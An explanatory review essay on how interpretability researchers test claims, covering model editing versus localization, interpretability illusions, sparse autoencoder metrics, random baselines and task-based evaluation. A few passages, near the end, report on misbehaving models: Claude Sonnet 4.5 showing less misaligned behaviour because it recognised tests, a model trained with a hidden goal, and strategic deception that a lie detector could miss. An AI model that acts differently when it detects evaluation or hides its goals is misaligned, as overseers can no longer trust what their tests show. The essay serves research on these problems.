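Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better where tracing places a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how far a ROME edit at each layer raised the probability of a false answer:

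edit success = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly *less* successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict:

| Information used | Variation explained (R²) |
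|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew the layer, the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues missed this because they averaged over facts before comparing layers. Suppose tracing places six of ten facts in the middle layers, two in early layers and two in late ones. Edits in the middle layers work for all ten facts, while edits elsewhere work for half, regardless of where tracing placed each fact. On average, tracing and editing both favor the middle layers, but knowing where tracing placed a particular fact wouldn't help in choosing where to edit it.

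The R² figures probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never raised R² by more than 3.2 points. It helped most when the edited model had to produce the true answer from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

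These results don't show that causal tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues think it may correctly identify where a model carries information, which is a different question from where an edit will work.

### The best possible edit at random places

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where the evidence from editing looked very strong but disappeared under a fairer comparison. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between words. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each head's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones, then chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

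The standard edit adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The vector points from the average activation for false answers towards the average for truthful ones. Wang and Veitch scored the edited model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then repeated the test with 16 sets of 16 random heads. Editing the chosen heads worked much better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

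That comparison favored the chosen heads, because the researchers used the same activations to select the heads and calculate the edits. A head with an inaccurate probe also gets a noisy edit, so editing that head may fail because of the noise rather than the location.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained a small update that made truthful answers more likely relative to false ones, but allowed it to write only to the selected heads. As a benchmark, they trained similar updates across all the attention heads. The results changed completely:

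| Where they edited | Standard edit | Best edit they could find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads chosen by probing | Clear improvement | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the chosen heads |
| One random head | Not reported | 5 of 24 heads matched training all heads |

None of the five heads where a single-head edit succeeded had high probing accuracy. The single-head edits were not entirely local, because their strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. But the same was true of edits at the chosen heads, so this doesn't explain why random heads did as well.

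This is one behavior in one model, so it doesn't refute other claims about location, but it does show that even a near-perfect edit at a single head isn't enough to establish such a claim. Wang and Veitch add that researchers should say what they mean by "localized". If they only mean that editing these heads can change the behavior, a successful edit proves it by definition. But to claim that someone could monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads, they need to show that the behavior depends on those heads.

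### How an edit creates a behavior

A strong edit can produce a behavior at a place that played no part in it before. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny network as an example. It copies its input to its output through three units:

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
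| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, after the edit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 1 follows the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose researchers think the sum of units 1 and 2 carries the input. They take that sum from the run with input 5 and impose it on the run with input 1, which raises both units by 2. The output becomes 5, as they predicted, even though the unedited network uses only unit 3.

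Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on a task that requires choosing between two names. Changing one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, yet replacing the whole layer's activations, which include that direction, slightly strengthened it. They also showed that ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to edits of this kind, which would explain why ROME works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

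In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions. They consider the effects real facts about how networks represent information, and point out that the edit in GPT-2 changed the chosen name at most 4.2% of the time. They also show that one of Makelov and colleagues' tests for illusions would wrongly reject unit 3. These are good reasons to doubt that test, but unit 2 is still inactive in every unedited run, so an account of how the network normally works shouldn't give it a role. The same caution applies when researchers steer a model with sparse autoencoder features.

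### Stronger evidence

Removing a component is a more direct test of whether the network needs it. In one of two tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of an edit's effect. Matched removals elsewhere left the effect intact, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. The result also held on separate data. In the other task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

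Removing a component can fail to show that it matters if other components can take over its role. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical solutions by five language models. Removing one layer's contribution to the sign usually did almost nothing. But in Llama-3.3-70B, removing the contributions of five selected layers together weakened the wrong sign more than removing those of any of 40 random sets of five layers.

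Their study also shows why researchers should test an edit on cases it should not change. Subtracting a "minus" direction from Llama corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new calculus problems. Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across the models, so the effect depended on the specific direction. However, on another task the same edit reversed 95% of Llama's *correct* minus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. A test on errors alone would not have revealed that the direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake".

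A failed edit isn't conclusive either. In Phi-4, almost all the wrong signs emerged late in the network, as in the other models, but the edit changed only about 4% of them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to the model writing the sign across about 15 layers.

Researchers should also compare their edit with equally well-optimized edits of the same size elsewhere in the model. This comparison is more informative when the edits are small. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models and found that small edits at the identified places generally worked better than random ones. The gap often narrowed as the edits grew, because larger random sets were more likely to include relevant components. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that identified places have a clearer advantage for factual knowledge than for skills.

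### When edits are good evidence

The best defence of using edits as evidence is that demanding tests can reveal differences between edit locations that simple tests miss. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sport three language models associated with particular athletes. They edited the layers where a probe could first read the athlete's sport, reasoning that these layers retrieve the fact and later layers only express it in the output. If so, an edit to the earlier layers should carry over to new question formats, while an edit to the later ones might not.

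The prediction held. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used for editing, the lookup edits produced the new answer far more often than edits guided by causal tracing. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the lost accuracy came back after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by tracing. The lookup edits had a much smaller advantage when the researchers edited every athlete in a sport. Even so, these tests, together with a comparison against random edits of the same size, provide much better evidence than a single changed answer.

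Even a durable edit does not prove that the edited weights are where the model stored the information. To test methods against a known location, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models so that personal details of invented people changed only preselected weights. They then tried to remove the details with several existing methods and with one that was given the location of those weights. The best existing method removed email addresses from the smaller model almost as well as the informed method. But its changes barely distinguished the preselected weights from the others, scoring 0.515 where chance is 0.5, while the informed method scored 0.915.

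The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses after further training meant to bring them back. For phone and driver's license numbers, however, the best existing method resisted this training equally well. Targeting the correct location can therefore make an edit more durable, but it isn't always necessary. Knowing where a model stores information also doesn't establish where to edit. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) identified where a model held planted information and found that this did not predict which edit would work better.

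## Judging sparse autoencoder features by their usefulness

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent another model's activations using a few active features from a large set. Researchers use it because activations are hard to read directly. Each layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, for example, represents every word or part of a word as 2,304 numbers, and a single number may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers hope that each of the autoencoder's features will respond to only one concept, such as legal terminology.

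### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns the activation *x* into feature strengths *z*, and a decoder uses them to build a copy of the activation, *x̂*:

*z* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

Training adjusts the matrices *A* and *D* and the offsets *a* and *d*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be switched off at any moment. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the copy when it is active. Training minimizes this loss:

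loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that encourages sparsity, and *λ* sets its weight. For example, the activation might be (3, 4), and three features might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or the last one alone at strength 5. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 for the pair and only 5 for the single feature, so the penalty favors the single feature. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

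No term in the loss depends on whether anyone can understand the features. People or language models label them after training.

### The usual measures

Researchers measure reconstruction quality in two main ways. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect copy scores 1. "Loss recovered" measures how well the original model still works when the copies replace its activations. Suppose a language model's loss is normally 3, rises to 10 when zeros replace the activations, and is 3.7 with the copies. The autoencoder has recovered 6.3 of the 7 points of added loss, or 90%.

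The usual measure of sparsity is the average number of active features, called L0.

The automatic interpretability score is a kind of simulatability test. A language model is given texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "math expressions". A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Random guessing scores 0.5 when half of the new texts activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts when the feature activates, but it doesn't show that the original model uses the feature, or that knowing about the feature would help anyone predict the model's outputs.

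### Better reconstruction without better understanding

Papers on new autoencoder designs often report lower reconstruction error at the same L0. This is a performance gain, since the autoencoder is better at the task it was trained for. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature. A reader would learn nothing from this giant lookup table about how the model represents concepts.

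The pressure for sparsity can even make features harder to understand. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature might fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5% that other features have absorbed. The label "starts with S" would be wrong for the missed words.

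Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared reconstruction with feature recovery on artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs with the correct number of features and the correct L0 (the average number active at once). When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

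Real features probably differ widely in how often they occur. When the artificial features also varied widely in frequency, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, mainly the most frequent ones. Explained variance alone therefore could not show which design had recovered more features.

### Testing against randomness

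Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers test interpretability measures by comparing trained networks with random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind weight randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted copies of them. The random copies were useless at predicting text, but their features often received interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, especially at larger sizes.

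The scores carried some information, because they fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random starting vector every time it appeared. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but tended to stay low in random models.

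Features from a random model can be easy to describe and even faithful to the simple things that model does, so a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has revealed what a model learned in training.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In another, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. The abstract compares the random baselines with fully trained autoencoders on three measures:

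- interpretability: 0.87 against 0.90
- probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession: 0.69 against 0.72
- causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language spoken there: 0.73 against 0.72

These pairs make the baselines look stronger than any one of them was, because the probing and editing figures come from different versions. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B.

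| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The "near random" directions could still change somewhat during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) could be learned. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves about 10%, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

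Across two language models, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training therefore seems to improve the features, but much less than the raw scores suggest. Random directions score 0.69 on probing, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

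Better measures can tell trained autoencoders from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photos in which people had labeled objects or the traits of birds. They matched each label with up to three autoencoder features that together fired on the same photos. They then changed one thing in a photo, such as making a plain belly striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected.

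The score on edited photos dropped to near zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, and the matching score also fell clearly. Three older measures were unreliable, and one was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. However, the untrained autoencoder was a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained versions. The method also can't score a feature on a concept that nobody labeled. People supplied the labels, but no one tested whether the features helped people understand the vision models.

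### Comparisons on practical tasks

In 2025, several teams tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for anything besides reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 of them on eight measures and found that gains in reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better practical performance. The Matryoshka design, which learns nested sets of features, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts better. On several of the tasks, methods without an autoencoder did better than any autoencoder.

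Some of these tests were unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on two of them could fall as an autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, and on several measures a different design scored best each time. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly separated the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers may rely on reconstruction scores partly because they are more consistent than most of the alternatives, but consistency doesn't make them a measure of understanding.

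*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. Strengthening a "cake" feature, for instance, should make the model write about cake. A language model rates the result from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean:

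steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Fluent text about cake therefore scores badly if it doesn't follow the instruction. The paper's main result, stated in its subtitle, is that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these steering scores with automatic interpretability scores for 90 autoencoders. The rank correlation was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved considerably and the correlation vanished. One possible reason is that the interpretability score is about when a feature fires, while steering depends on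 the effect of strengthening it. For example, strengthening a feature that fires on every mention of cake won't necessarily make the model bring up cake.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues report that probes using autoencoder features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

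Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, and sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

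### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that these negative results come from tasks that act on known concepts, which they distinguish from discovering unknown ones. Researchers who want to detect harmful prompts can collect examples and train a probe, but they can't do this for a concept they haven't thought of. An autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers can use it to look for such concepts, for example an unexpected pattern in medical notes that predicts patients' health.

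This is a good reason not to dismiss autoencoders just because they lose to probes. Google DeepMind's team agrees that autoencoders are useful for discovery, and cites the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But discovery methods also need to be compared with baselines, such as asking a language model to read the same notes and propose patterns.

A useful discovery also doesn't prove that the feature is faithful. Suppose a feature from the hospital network leads researchers to notice that patients who miss appointments often return to hospital. They can confirm this in new records without the autoencoder, and it would still be true if the feature had come from random directions. Because the finding is about patients, the researchers would need a separate test to show that the network uses missed appointments.

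Kantamneni and Engels leave open the possibility that future autoencoders will be more useful than current ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't support claims about current features.

### The case for judging by tasks

Some of the field's leading researchers think practical results are the best way to judge interpretability research, which may seem to conflict with requiring separate evidence for usefulness and understanding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers easily fool themselves and that tasks with objective outcomes are the best protection. The team spent much of 2024 improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity, and later concluded that it would have progressed much faster by measuring success on tasks. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what a lower but still imperfect error meant, and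 the team learned more from its failures on practical tasks.

The argument is persuasive because understanding should usually let people do something they couldn't do before. A measure such as explained variance has no established link to understanding, and its lack of practical use doesn't make it a purer test. Google DeepMind's team also points out that a task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. The score measures what people found out about the model rather than how well the model performs.

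Other tasks don't require much understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. Google DeepMind's team cites this as a success with a "highly incomplete understanding" of the model.

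A commenter on the *Pragmatic Vision* post objected that focusing on impact may steer people away from basic science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The post already partly addresses this objection by allowing curiosity-driven research, as long as the researchers eventually test their insights, and it counts a correct prediction about the model as a test.

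### When success on a task is good evidence

Practical success supports an interpretability claim if the method is compared with strong baselines that don't use interpretability, the task requires the claimed understanding, and the researchers predicted the result in advance.

A strong baseline is a simple method that researchers have tried as hard to make work as the method they are testing. If a classifier built from autoencoder features detects 90% of harmful prompts but a linear probe detects 93%, the features were not needed to make detection possible. In the hidden-goal study, the right comparison would be a team with the same time and access to the model but no interpretability tools, since people may discover the goal just by talking to the model.

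Whether a task requires understanding depends on the claim being tested. People can detect harmful prompts without knowing how the model represents harm, so even if sparse autoencoders clearly beat linear probes at this, it would be weak evidence of understanding. Predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user is more demanding, because someone with the wrong explanation would probably choose the wrong change. Researchers should also check that people can't succeed through a shortcut. Google DeepMind's team warns of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a poor benchmark but miss strategic deception.

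Making a prediction in advance stops researchers from choosing a flattering task or interpretation afterwards. Google DeepMind's team expected interpretable classifiers to be more robust, so they expected classifiers with a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data. Mostly, they didn't. Without the prediction, the researchers could have dismissed this result as irrelevant to interpretability. The result counts against the common assumption that a readable classifier will generalize better, though it doesn't show that the features were unreadable.

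The hospital's engineers could design a test that meets all three conditions. Suppose they find an autoencoder feature that fires for patients who live alone, and claim that the network uses it to raise those patients' predicted risk. Before testing this, they write down that switching the feature off will lower the predicted risk by about five points for patients who live alone and leave it unchanged for other patients. They then run the test and repeat it with equally strong edits at random places and with a direction from a linear probe for "lives alone".

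If only the feature has the predicted effect, the engineers have good evidence that the network uses this information and that they needed an autoencoder to find it. If the probe's direction works equally well, the network may still use the information, but the engineers have no evidence that they needed the autoencoder. If random edits also have the effect, the test supports neither conclusion.

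### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose similar standards for interpretability in general. They argue that a claim should be falsifiable (a test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds across repeated runs and different data) and predictive (it says what the model will do in new cases). They rate four families of methods:

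| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings apply to whole families, so a particular study may do better or worse. The low rating for the reproducibility of autoencoders is reasonable because their features depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to generalize to ordinary web text. Researchers could miss this problem after success on a single task, so they should repeat the test with autoencoders trained on other data and from other random starting points.

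Their main example shows why prediction matters even when a claim fits all the available data. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron that fires on the word controls the choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings fit every example, and under either one, switching the neuron off would change the translation. Researchers should therefore test a sentence that says the doctor is a woman, because the two readings lead to different predictions about it.
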